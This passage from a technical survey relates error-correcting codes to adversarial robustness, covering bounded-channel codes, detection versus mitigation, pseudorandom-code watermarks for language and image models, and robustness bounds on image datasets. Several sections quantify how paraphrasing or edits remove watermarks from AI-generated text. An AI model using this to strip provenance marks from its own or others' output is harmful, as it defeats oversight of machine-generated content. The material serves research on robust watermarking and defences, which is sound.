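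Proven results for detectors and classifiers closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best proven accuracy for a classifier was 39% when each colour value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and a detector had a proven accuracy of 37% at 8 steps. At 8 steps for the classifier and 16 for the detector, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### A code that corrects 10% and detects 90%

Against an unbounded channel, a decoder that both corrects and detects errors has to divide the code's distance between the two tasks. Suppose an ordinary code has length 1,000, rate 0.9 and minimum distance 101, and its decoder corrects up to 30 errors and rejects everything else. The decoder returns a wrong message only if the received string is within 30 positions of a wrong codeword, which takes at least 71 changes. It therefore detects up to 70 errors. For this code, the correction and detection limits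 always add up to 100.

Silbak and Wichs do much better against bounded channels. For any ρ below 1/2 and any small ε > 0, they construct a code of rate 1 − ρ − ε with a single decoder that corrects a fraction ρ of errors and detects a fraction 1 − ρ − ε. Setting ρ = 0.1 gives the last row of this table, in which the figures are approximate:

| Code of rate 0.9 | Corrects | Detects |
|---|---|---|
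| Ordinary code, used only to detect | 0% | 10% |
| Ordinary code, correcting as much as it can | 5% | 5% |
| Silbak and Wichs, bounded channel | 10% | 90% |

The code is the hash-based construction described earlier, with one extra check. After decoding the control part, which holds the seed and hash, the decoder compares the result with what it received and rejects if they differ in too many positions.

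Suppose that n = 1,000, any two control codewords differ in at least 991 positions, and the decoder allows 100 differences. If the channel changes 890 symbols, the control part is still at least 101 positions away from every wrong control codeword. The decoder therefore either rejects or recovers the sender's own seed and hash, and the channel would need a hash collision to make it accept a wrong message.

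The decoder again divides a distance between correction and detection, but it now uses the distance of the control code, which can be close to n even when the whole code has a high rate. If the channel changes between 100 and 890 symbols, the receiver may lose the message but will almost never get a wrong one.

### Accepted neighbours that nobody can find

By Tramèr's argument, a code that detects 89% of errors should correct about 44%. This is impossible at rate 0.9, because a channel can blank out 200 of the 1,000 symbols, and the other 800 cannot determine a message of 900 symbols. With an alphabet of q symbols, an average of q¹⁰⁰ messages are consistent with the symbols that remain. Their codewords all lie within 200 changes of the received string, and the decoder would accept any of them. Searching within that distance for a string the decoder accepts would succeed, but it would almost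 certainly return the wrong message.

The proof fails where it assumes that the detector correctly labels every accepted input within distance b of x. Against bounded attackers, a detector guarantees only that no efficient attacker can find an accepted input with a wrong label. Such inputs may still exist in enormous numbers, and an unlimited search will find them. An efficient search would repair the proof, because an attacker who fooled the new classifier could run the same search. The attacker would then efficiently find an accepted input with a wrong label within distance b of x, which the detector's guarantee rules out.

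The signed inputs of Garg and colleagues show the same effect in classification. When the label is the first bit of a signed random string, a classifier that may reject withstands 1,000 bit flips by any efficient attacker. A classifier that must always answer can be defeated with at most 257 flips, although Tramèr's factor of two would suggest that one could withstand 500. The attacker overwrites the first bit and the whole 256-bit signature with random bits. Nothing in the altered input then depends on the label, so every classifier that has to answer is wrong half the time.

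In the opposite direction, Silbak and Wichs point out that a self-seeded code that corrects a fraction ρ of errors still detects a fraction 2ρ, because building the midpoint between two known codewords requires no search.

Tramèr's method of building a detector from a classifier is less useful against computationally bounded attackers. The detector rejects any input with a differently labelled neighbour, even if no efficient attacker could find that neighbour. On the codeword task at rate 0.6, almost every clean input has such a neighbour within 205 changes, so a detector with that search radius would reject nearly everything.

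### Detection and mitigation without a budget

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a related question with no perturbation budget. (The paper also circulates as *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*) A trainer produces a model f, gives it to the attacker, and may keep some private information. The attacker sends back a batch of arbitrary inputs, and a defender with the private information responds.

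In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to raise an alarm. In defence by mitigation, it also supplies its own answers. All parties run in polynomial time, but the trainer sees more samples of the task than the attacker or the defender. Both kinds of defence must meet three conditions, apart from a small probability of failure:

- Correctness: f makes few errors on ordinary inputs.
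- Completeness: a batch of ordinary inputs does not set off the alarm.
- Soundness: on the attacker's batch, either the alarm goes off or the answers are nearly all right. For detection these are f's answers, and for mitigation they are the defender's.

For classification, a defence that detects bad batches can be converted into one that mitigates them, and vice versa. A defender who can detect bad batches can mitigate by returning f's answers together with the alarm. To detect bad batches, a defender who can mitigate compares its own answers with f's and raises the alarm if they differ too often. This works because each input has only one right label, so if both sets of answers are nearly all right, they must agree on nearly all inputs. If the permitted error rate is 1%, the alarm goes off when more than 4% of the answers differ, and the resulting detector catches batches on which f errs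 more than 7% of the time.

Gluch and Goldwasser note that their conversion is efficient, unlike Tramèr's. It is also easier to achieve, because a mitigating defender may still flag an input instead of answering. Neither definition requires correction in the coding-theory sense, which means a right answer for every altered input within the limit. Their equivalence is therefore compatible with a code that detects nine times as many errors as it corrects.

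### A task where answering is easier than detecting

The conversion from mitigation to detection fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers. Two good models may answer nearly every input differently, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an attack. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

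Each input has a level k and contains a short proof that k different signatures exist on one fixed message. A valid answer proves that at least k + ⌊√k⌋ exist. The proofs reveal nothing about the signatures behind them. Level k has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Every sample supplies one new signature, and a model trained on K samples can answer up to roughly level K. Half of all inputs are encrypted with a scheme that lets the model compute an encrypted answer without decrypting the input.

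The attacker starts with an input of level 1 and repeatedly feeds f's answers back into f, reaching levels 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and so on. For K = 10,000, it needs a couple of hundred rounds to reach an input that f cannot answer. It works under encryption and checks each answer with a decryption key that came with one of its samples. It then submits the hard input in encrypted form half the time, and an ordinary unencrypted input otherwise. The defender cannot distinguish an encrypted input of level 10,000 from one of level 1, so it cannot flag the hard input without also flagging ordinary inputs.

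The defender can still answer, and it never needs the alarm. It kept the trainer's signatures private, and it collects about 2√K more by drawing a number of fresh samples proportional to √K. For K = 10,000, this lets it answer about 200 levels further, while f's own answers take the attacker only about 100 levels further. The result holds even if the attacker draws a fixed fraction of K samples, whereas the attack on detection needs only a constant number.

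The attack therefore transfers to every model trained with K samples but fails on models trained with slightly more. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch et al., 2025) proves that every learning task has a defence, a watermarking scheme, or an attack that fools all efficient defenders.

With an ordinary code, detecting errors is no harder than correcting them, because a decoder that can correct errors can also detect them by encoding its answer again and comparing the result with what it received. In the generative task, however, there is no damage to detect, because the attacker submits a valid but very rare input. The defender succeeds because it has more samples than the attacker, much as Guruswami and Smith's decoder succeeds because it has more computing time than the channel.

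## Recognising watermarked text and images

A company that runs a language model or an image generator controls the random choices behind every output. It can use them to hide a signal, called a watermark, and later test whether a given text or image contains it. This test is a classifier with two labels, "from this generator" and "not from this generator". Unlike ordinary photographs, the inputs with the first label come from an encoder. The attacker is anyone who edits the output to remove the signal.

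### Codewords that look random

A company could use the same secret random string x to drive the model's choices in every response, and a detector could then check whether a text agrees with x more often than chance. If the tokens (the units in which a model writes) were single bits that copied x, this would work against any attacker who changes fewer than half of them. However, Christ and Gunn (2024) point out in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that the token at any given position would then lean the same way in every response. Choosing among many stored strings makes responses more varied, but the detector has to compare the text with each of them.

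Christ and Gunn replace the fixed string with fresh codewords from a pseudorandom code, which has a secret key and three properties:

- Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish any number of codewords from random strings.
- With the key, the decoder recognises a codeword despite a limited number of errors.
- The decoder almost never accepts a string that someone chose independently of the key.

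A watermark needs only a "zero-bit" code, which has a single message, "watermarked". Using one fixed string as the codeword would already tolerate almost 50% errors, so the cryptography adds variety and secrecy, not error tolerance.

The first two properties conflict because error correction needs redundancy and random strings have none. One simple construction computes each bit from the previous ℓ bits with a pseudorandom function, and the detector counts how often this rule holds. A single wrong bit can make ℓ + 1 of these checks fail, so the error fraction must stay well below 1/ℓ. A smaller ℓ tolerates more errors, but the same ℓ-bit strings then recur sooner and reveal the pattern. With ℓ = 40, they recur after about a million codewords, and the code tolerates an error rate far below 2.5%.

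### Hidden parity checks

Christ and Gunn's main construction resembles the linear code with planted checks by Degwekar and colleagues, but its checks are much smaller:

1. The key generator draws r random sets of t positions, with t proportional to log n. It then draws a random linear code in which every codeword has an even number of 1s in each set.
2. The encoder picks a random codeword, flips a small share of its bits at random, and adds a fixed random mask.
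3. The decoder removes the mask and counts the sets with an even number of 1s. It accepts if the count is clearly above half.

Without the mask, a string of zeros would pass every check under every key.

A random string passes about half the checks. If each bit of a codeword is wrong with probability e, a check holds with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2.

For e = 0.2 and t = 3, the damaged codeword passes each check with probability 60.8%. Out of 10,000 checks, it passes about 6,080, while a random string passes about 5,000, give or take 50. For t = 10 the probability falls to 50.3%, and the detector needs around a million checks to distinguish the two reliably.

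Small checks make the watermark easier to detect, but they are also easier for an attacker to find. Anyone can find a check on three positions by searching all sets of three. When each check uses t positions, with t a suitable multiple of log n, the decoder tolerates any fixed error fraction below 1/2, and the search takes roughly n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial.

The security proof assumes either that LPN is hard even for algorithms that run for about 2^√n steps, or that ordinary LPN and the "planted XOR" problem are both hard. Planted XOR is hard if no efficient algorithm can tell a random linear code from one with a single small check hidden in it.

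### Steering a model with a codeword

Suppose the model's next token is 1 with probability p, and the next bit of the codeword is x. Christ and Gunn choose the token as follows:

- If p is at most 1/2, the token is 1 with probability 2p when x = 1, and is always 0 when x = 0.
- If p is above 1/2, the token is always 1 when x = 1, and is 1 with probability 2p − 1 when x = 0.

Since x looks like a fair coin toss, the token is still 1 with probability p overall. For example, with p = 0.3, the token is 1 in 60% of cases when x = 1 and never when x = 0, which averages to 30%. The token then equals x in 80% of cases. The two agree with probability 1/2 plus the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the token always equals x when p = 1/2, but only 51% of the time when p = 0.99.

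A watermarked text is already a corrupted codeword before anyone attacks it, so the decoder has to handle both the model's errors and the attacker's. This is a serious constraint because real text has only about one bit of entropy (a measure of unpredictability) per word, according to *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025).

### Attackers who see many outputs

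Christ and Gunn's guarantee assumes that the errors do not depend on the key, but a real attacker can collect many texts with the same watermark. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach conjectured in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) that the code also withstands such attackers. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues proved this for a slightly modified version in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024). A polynomial-time attacker who has seen many codewords cannot prevent detection with an error fraction below 1/2, or recovery of a one-bit message with an error fraction below 1/4.

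Neither limit can be raised, even with a shared key, because random bits defeat detection at 1/2 and the midpoint attack works above 1/4. Alrabiah and colleagues also built a version that keeps the limit of 1/4 when the attacker can submit strings to the detector.

The attacker's limited computing time is essential here, since anyone who found the hidden checks could spoil them with far fewer changes. The 2025 code by Christ and colleagues does not have this weakness. It scrambles an ordinary codeword much as Lipton's scheme does, by permuting the positions and relabelling the symbols at each one. Unlike Lipton's key, its key is reused for every codeword, and the encoder adds random errors to each codeword. The "permuted codes conjecture" is that the results look random for a broad class of codes. Christ and colleagues show that the conjecture would fail for some codes if the encoder left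 out the permutation, the relabelling or the errors.

Decoding undoes the scrambling and then runs the code's ordinary decoder, so the code's usual worst-case guarantee applies even to an attacker with the key and unlimited computing time. The limit on the attacker's computing time is needed only to keep the watermark hidden. However, the conjecture is new and has had less scrutiny than LPN.

### Insertions and deletions

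Deleting one word shifts all the words after it, so about half of the later bits no longer match the codeword. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by replacing each codeword bit with a long block of random bits in which that bit is the majority. The decoder cuts the shortened sequence into equal blocks and takes the majority in each. These blocks line up only roughly with the originals, but the recovered bits are still right more often than not, and the pseudorandom code tolerates the remaining errors.

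*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) constructs a watermark that tolerates insertions and deletions chosen by an attacker, but its alphabet grows with the length of the codeword, which requires much more entropy per word than real text has. The 2025 code by Christ and colleagues tolerates such edits with a binary alphabet. If each token has α bits of entropy, the watermark provably survives a fraction of edits on the order of α⁷, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 0.5 this is about 0.8%, and for α = 0.1 it is one in ten million, before multiplying by a constant. The theorem shows that such a watermark can exist, but it guarantees little protection for ordinary text.

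### Images

Image generators fit the coding model better because many of them use a fixed-length representation. A latent diffusion model starts with a list of random numbers, the "latent", and gradually turns it into a picture. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) uses a codeword to set the signs of these numbers and leaves their sizes random. The detector runs the process approximately in reverse, reads the signs, and counts how many parity checks they satisfy.

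They tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose latent has 16,384 numbers, with 500 images for each of two sets of prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised every unaltered watermarked image. They then compared nine watermarks under ten types of attack. Heavy JPEG compression lowered their watermark's detection rate to 94% but also visibly blurred the images. No attack that kept a standard measure of image quality within a set limit brought the rate below 99%. Among the three watermarks that affected image quality least, theirs was the most robust. It could also carry a 512-bit message through many of the attacks, or about 2,500 bits if nobody altered the image.

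A neural network trained on 15,000 images to recognise the watermark without the key did no better than guessing on new images, although it learned to recognise every other watermark tested. This is weaker evidence of secrecy than it seems, because the tested version uses checks of only three positions. Gunn and colleagues advise against using this version where undetectability is critical, and Christ and colleagues note that a determined attacker could recover the key.

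The coding guarantee also depends on how many signs change in the latent, not how many pixels change in the image. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) states it as a limit on the Hamming distance between the original codeword and the recovered one. Only experiments can show how many signs a particular edit changes.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

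With a secret key, only the company and those it trusts can test a text. People may not want to send it private documents, and a company accused of generating harmful text has a reason to deny it. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) embed a digital signature that anyone can check:

1. The model writes a short passage as usual.
2. The company signs a hash of the passage and encodes the signature with an error-correcting code. It masks the result with a second hash of the passage, so that it looks random.
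3. For each bit of the masked codeword, the model writes another short block of text, trying again until the block's hash equals that bit.

The detector computes the hashes, removes the mask, decodes the signature, and checks it with the public key.

The code is meant to correct errors that arise as the model generates text, not those an attacker introduces. After "the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex", so if its hash gives the wrong bit, sampling again will not change it. The code can correct a limited number of these errors. An edit does more damage because each hash also depends on the earlier blocks, so changing one word scrambles all the later bits of that codeword. Changing the signed passage also invalidates the signature.

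The watermark is therefore guaranteed to survive only if a long run of text stays unchanged. With 8 tokens per block and a 400-bit encoded signature, this run is 2 × (8 + 8 × 400) = 6,416 tokens.

Micali and colleagues sign a message and then encode it, so the decoder repairs the message before checking the signature. A watermarked passage has to read as ordinary prose, so it cannot be an exact codeword. The code therefore protects only the signature and cannot repair changes to the passage. The signed inputs of Garg and colleagues have the same weakness.

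Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, make the signature tolerate changes to the text. They sign a hash that shows whether another text is within a given Hamming distance of the original, rather than an ordinary hash. This hash can combine the results of a linear code's parity checks on the text with a short collision-resistant digest. The detector subtracts the original's check results from those of an altered text, which gives the check results for the difference between the two. A list decoder then finds possible differences, and the detector uses the digest to identify the right one. Lin and colleagues trace this combination of list decoding and hashing partly to Micali and colleagues.

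Each block of text carries the signature of the block before it. The detector can recover the original wording, and nobody can feasibly write an accepted text that, outside its last block, is far from every genuine output. With a secret detection key, the scheme tolerates a constant fraction of substitutions in each block. The public version hides its signatures as Fairoze and colleagues do, and the fraction of substitutions it tolerates shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows. Both versions need the blocks to stay aligned, so inserting a word can defeat them.

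Tolerating changes is a problem when the watermark is used to assign blame. An attacker could turn a harmless text into an offensive one by changing a few words, and the company's signature would still be valid. Christ and Gunn therefore proposed two tests, a public one that recognises only verbatim passages and a secret one that tolerates errors. Lin and colleagues let the reader compare the altered text with the recovered original.

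A more general approach would sign a summary of what the content looks like or means. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that this works for images if the summary stays nearly the same under permitted changes and nobody can find a different image with a similar summary. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), such a watermark is possible in principle but intractable in practice until summaries become more robust.

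### Edits that preserve the meaning

A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a text while changing nearly all its words. If it replaces a fraction f of the tokens without regard to the codeword, about f/2 of all the bits carried by the text change. Replacing every token therefore gives an error fraction of 1/2, which leaves no signal even though the meaning may be the same.

Even a partial paraphrase can greatly increase the number of checks a detector needs. Suppose the tokens of the original text agree with the codeword 70% of the time, and each check covers three positions. The detector then needs about 6,100 checks to lift the count of satisfied checks five standard deviations above chance. If a paraphrase replaces half the tokens, agreement falls to 60% and the detector needs about 390,000 checks. In Christ and Gunn's construction, the codeword must be longer than the number of checks,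 so the text would also have to be far longer.

Published experiments show large losses. They mostly concern watermarks that do not use pseudorandom codes but also depend on many small preferences among tokens:

- *AliMark* (2026) tested texts of 12 sentences at a false-positive rate of 1%. Google's SynthID watermark went from 100% detection to between 0% and 10%, depending on the paraphrasing program. An older method, KGW, fell from 100% to 0.2% or less.
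- In *BiMark* (2025), SynthID's detection rate under one setting of a paraphrasing program fell from 97% to 50% for texts of 50 tokens, but only from 100% to 97% for texts of 300 tokens.
- *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports detection rates of 35% and 57% after paraphrasing for its own watermark on two language models. On a scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts 1, the paraphrases scored 0.63 for similarity to the originals. Two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13.

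The first result shows that some paraphrases leave almost no detectable signal in a text of moderate length. The second shows that longer texts retain more of the signal, which agrees with the calculation above.

One response is to attach the watermark to the text's meaning, which *PASA* (2026) does using a numerical representation of that meaning. After automatic word replacement, it detected 93% of texts from one model at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 73.5% for KGW, and it also did best under paraphrasing. The symbols of the code are then features of the meaning, much as they are features of the latent in an image. A coding guarantee would still require a limit on how many of these features a paraphrase can change, and a language has no fixed limit.

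No watermark can survive every edit that preserves quality. Christ and colleagues cite a proof that an attacker who can turn any response into a random one of equal quality can always remove the watermark. Someone with a comparable model can generate an unwatermarked response without using the original.

People may also disagree about whether the label "from this generator", which describes where a text came from, still applies after someone has rewritten every sentence. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single rule for closeness between texts could match all such judgements, which is one reason their detector returns the original wording.

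## Natural images compared with codewords

Unlike watermarked images, ordinary photographs have no encoder to place pictures of cats far from pictures of dogs or to add redundancy that a classifier can check. Photographs might still share some of the properties of codewords that matter for robustness, and researchers have measured several of these properties.

### How far apart the classes are

The number of errors a code can correct depends on its minimum distance. In an image collection, the corresponding quantity is the smallest distance between two images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured it for four standard collections using the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between two images in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 may change every colour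 value in an image by up to about 8 steps out of 255.

For every training image, Yang and colleagues searched for the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each collection, and the last column gives half that distance. An attacker whose budget is smaller than that half-distance cannot reach a point midway between two classes.

| Collection | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance |
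|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.100 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

These figures leave out a few faulty images. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and three pictures in Restricted ImageNet are labelled as both cat and dog. Test images were slightly further from the training images of other classes, with a minimum distance of 0.220 for CIFAR-10.

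The usual budget is smaller than half the distance between classes in all four collections, so a robust classifier for these images exists. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest image. If an attacker shifts a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, the altered image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that withstands every change smaller than r. The argument is the same as for nearest-codeword decoding, with a class of images in place of each codeword.

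Limiting a channel's computing time helps a code when the channel can make more errors than half the minimum distance. The perturbation budgets usually used for images are well below half the minimum distance between images of different classes. For these images, a classifier exists that withstands attackers with unlimited computing time, so there is no classical limit for cryptography to overcome.

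### A list of codewords that nobody has

The receiver of a coded message knows every codeword, but a classifier has only its training images, and a new photograph is not a corrupted copy of any of them. The theorem by Yang and colleagues assumes that the classifier can measure an image's distance to an entire class, including pictures that nobody has taken yet.

In a side experiment, they gave the images random labels and measured the distances again. Images with different labels were still more than twice the budget apart. The minimum distance was 0.231 on MNIST, where twice the budget is 0.2, and about 0.1 on CIFAR-10, where it is 0.062. These two datasets therefore pass the separation test even with meaningless labels. The test mostly shows that a few tens of thousands of images are very thinly spread in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

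The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of a different class was 0.479. When the labels were random, it was 0.475. About nine in ten training images have a different random label from the test image, so 0.475 is close to the average distance to the nearest training image of any class. An image's own class is therefore hardly closer than the others, and assigning a new photograph to the class of its nearest training image would work poorly under this distance, even with no attacker.

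Neural networks do far better than this on unaltered images, but they lose much of their accuracy under attack. An ordinary network trained by Yang and colleagues labelled 93.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. With adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, accuracy under attack was 43.5% on test images and about 93% on training images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap and helped one method reach 52.3% on attacked test images.

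Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the test images, and it classified 99.99% of them correctly under attack. This shows that an ordinary network architecture can represent a classifier that is robust on almost all of these images. The difficulty is finding one that also works on images outside the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches the same conclusion and stresses the amount of training data.

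In the artificial tasks where a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, the learner lacks computing time. For images, the learner seems to lack mainly data, although the experiments do not rule out a computational obstacle too.

### Images whose budgets overlap

With a larger budget, the attacker can reach some midpoints between classes, and the number of images this affects becomes important. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) compute this number with a graph in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Each image is a point, and a line joins two images of different classes if the attacker can turn both into the same picture. For the distances used here, this happens exactly when the two images are at most twice the budget apart.

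Suppose there are k images in each of two classes. The method finds a maximum matching, which is the largest set of joined pairs in which no image appears twice. As in the midpoint attack with a pool of examples, a classifier can be right about at most one image in each pair, so if there are M pairs, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least M/(2k).

For example, take three images of a 3 and three of a 7, and suppose one of the 3s overlaps all three 7s. The graph has three lines, but they all share an image, so M = 1 and the bound is 1/6. A classifier can achieve this by labelling the surroundings of the other five images correctly and mislabelling part of the surroundings of that 3.

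The same approach always works, because a theorem of Dénes Kőnig shows that one can choose M images that together touch every line in the graph. The classifier accepts errors on those M images. No overlaps remain among the others, so it can label them correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. The bound of M/(2k) is therefore exact for the given images, as Bhagoji and colleagues prove in a more general form.

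A computer can find a maximum matching in polynomial time, so an attacker who has the same images can enforce the bound against every classifier. Therefore, when a task consists of a fixed list of images in two classes, limiting the attacker's computing time cannot reduce the lowest achievable risk. Any benefit would have to come from images that the attacker has not seen and cannot feasibly construct.

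Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from class 3 and 2,000 from class 7 in each dataset. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the bound for handwritten digits was zero for almost every budget below 0.5. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every pixel medium grey, so all images become identical and every classifier has to guess. For CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, while published defences had worked only up to about 0.1.

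They also measured budgets in ℓ2 distance, the Euclidean length of the change. Here the bounds rise above zero more gradually, and trained classifiers did worse than the bounds require. The bound reached random guessing at a much larger budget for the two CIFAR-10 classes than for the digits. Yet adversarial training stopped working on the CIFAR-10 classes at a budget of 1.5, compared with 3.8 for digits and 4.8 for pictures of clothing. The classes furthest apart were therefore the hardest to classify robustly, which suggests that distance was not the main obstacle.

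### More than two classes

With three or more classes, considering images only in pairs is not enough. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) replaces the graph with a "conflict hypergraph", in which a single link can join several images if the attacker can turn all of them into the same picture.

If the attacker can turn three images from different classes into the same picture, the classifier can be right about only one of them, so its best accuracy is 1/3. Suppose instead that each pair has a picture in common but no picture is within reach of all three. A classifier that picks between the two possible labels with equal probability at each shared picture is then right half the time on every image. The lowest possible error is 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, even though the pairwise overlaps are the same. The method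 finds the lowest error for a whole dataset by linear programming, with one constraint for each link, which is that the probabilities of classifying the linked images correctly add up to at most 1.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the theory to bounds that depend on the geometry of the distributions the images come from. Such bounds matter because a bound of zero for a sample of images does not prove that the bound is zero for all images in the same classes. More images can add overlaps between classes but cannot remove existing ones.

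### How robust the best classifiers are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker alters them. The best-known ranking is RobustBench, whose main test uses CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports robust accuracy of 70.69% for one leading network from 2023 and 43.21% for an older baseline. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists what appears to be the same 2023 network in fifth place and a network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first.

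Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported a robust accuracy of about 74% for their best network. They also extrapolated to more data and larger networks, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

To find out why, they showed people some of the altered images that had fooled the network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. The study was small, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so they contain little detail. Still, it suggests that a change within the 8/255 budget can affect what people see in an image, even though no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes lie within 16/255 of each other. An altered image can become ambiguous to people without coming close to any image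 of another class in the dataset.

Other collections are harder. *VanillaBench* (2026) found robust accuracies between 26% and 64% on ImageNet at half the CIFAR-10 budget. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the range was 16% to 54% at the full CIFAR-10 budget. Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary networks of the same design.

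All of these figures come from particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. Even as they stand, the best CIFAR-10 network fails on about 26% of the test images, far more than the 10% or so on which people would apparently fail. The overlaps between known images do not force any errors at that budget.

### A budget that reaches every pixel

Part of the difficulty may come from what the attacker's budget limits. Code designers usually assume a Hamming budget, which limits how many symbols the attacker can change, so they spread the message over many symbols. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every symbol a little, which makes spreading information thinly a weakness.

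Bhagoji and colleagues have an exact formula for a simple case with two classes and Gaussian noise. Suppose an input has one strong feature, which averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, and 10,000 weak features, which average +0.03 and −0.03. Each feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier for unaltered inputs weights each feature in proportion to its average and adds them up. Together the weak features contribute more to the decision than the strong one, and the classifier gets 0.016% of inputs wrong.

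An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.03 can cancel the weak features completely, and the same classifier then errs on about 14% of inputs. A classifier that uses only the strong feature errs on 2.4% under attack, the lowest possible error, and on 2.3% without an attack. Accuracy on unaltered inputs and robustness therefore require different classifiers in this example. If a Hamming budget allowed changes to only a few features, the attacker could not cancel the weak ones, and a classifier could benefit from them.

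Natural images may well contain many weak features of this kind, which an ordinary network would learn to use because they help on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues point out that the trade-off in this type of example depends on the classes overlapping, which they do because Gaussian noise is unbounded. They find no such overlap in the image collections at the usual perturbation budgets, and conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the images.

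### An efficient attack on independent coordinates

The evidence so far concerns what classifiers can achieve, not whether limiting the attacker's computing time could make images safer at larger budgets. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that, for inputs with independent coordinates, this limit does not help once the Hamming budget exceeds about √n. If a classifier already errs on some inputs, their attack can change almost any input into one that it misclassifies.

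The attacker needs to be able to query the classifier and the correct labels, and to draw samples from the distribution. It goes through the coordinates in order. At each stage, p is the probability that the classifier would err if the remaining coordinates were drawn at random. The attacker estimates p by trying many random completions. For each coordinate, it then follows these rules, where λ is a small threshold:

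1. If some value for this coordinate would raise p by at least λ, the attacker writes in the best such value.
2. Otherwise, if the existing value would lower p by more than λ, the attacker replaces it with a value that does not lower p.
3. In all other cases, it leaves the coordinate alone.

No randomness remains after the last coordinate, so p is either 0 or 1, and the attacker wins if it is 1. The coordinates the attacker leaves unchanged move p up or down by small random amounts that mostly cancel out. If λ is somewhat smaller than 1/√n, these movements are very unlikely to bring p from a constant starting value down to 0. The replacements raise p, and since p cannot exceed 1, the attacker makes only on the order of √n of them.

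The proven bound is less impressive when the classifier is accurate. If it errs on a share μ of ordinary inputs, raising the error to ρ takes at most

(2/μ) √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

changes on average. For n = 10,000, μ = 25% and ρ = 90%, this is about 1,400 changes. For μ = 1%, the formula gives about 35,000, which is more than the number of coordinates, so it guarantees nothing.

When p starts at 1%, a single coordinate that the attacker leaves alone can lower it to 0, because a fall of 0.01 may not reach the threshold. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) fixes this by using ratios. Its attack replaces a coordinate if doing so would multiply p by at least e^λ, or if keeping the existing value would divide p by at least e^λ. A coordinate that the attacker leaves alone can then never bring p down to 0, so p must end at 1.

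To count the replacements, one follows the logarithm of p, which has to rise from ln μ to 0. Each replacement contributes at least λ to the rise, and each random coordinate costs at most λ²/2 on average. If T is the average number of replacements, then

λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

The best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n ln(1/μ)). For n = 10,000 and a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, the bound is about 303 changes, or 3% of the coordinates. This assumes that the attacker knows p exactly. In practice, the attacker has to estimate p from samples and gives up if p becomes too small to estimate, but Etesami and colleagues show that this rarely happens.

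Simpler attacks would fail on some of these tasks. Suppose a classifier errs on 10,000-bit strings with fewer than 5,000 ones, and the attacker has a string with 5,100. Flipping 101 of the ones is enough to cause an error. But 200 random flips would hit about 102 ones and 98 zeros, which lowers the number of ones by only about 4. Etesami and colleagues prove that an attacker who queries only strings near the original can need exponentially many queries. Their attack avoids this limit by trying completions that are far from the original, although the string it outputs is close.

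### Where codewords and photographs differ from this case

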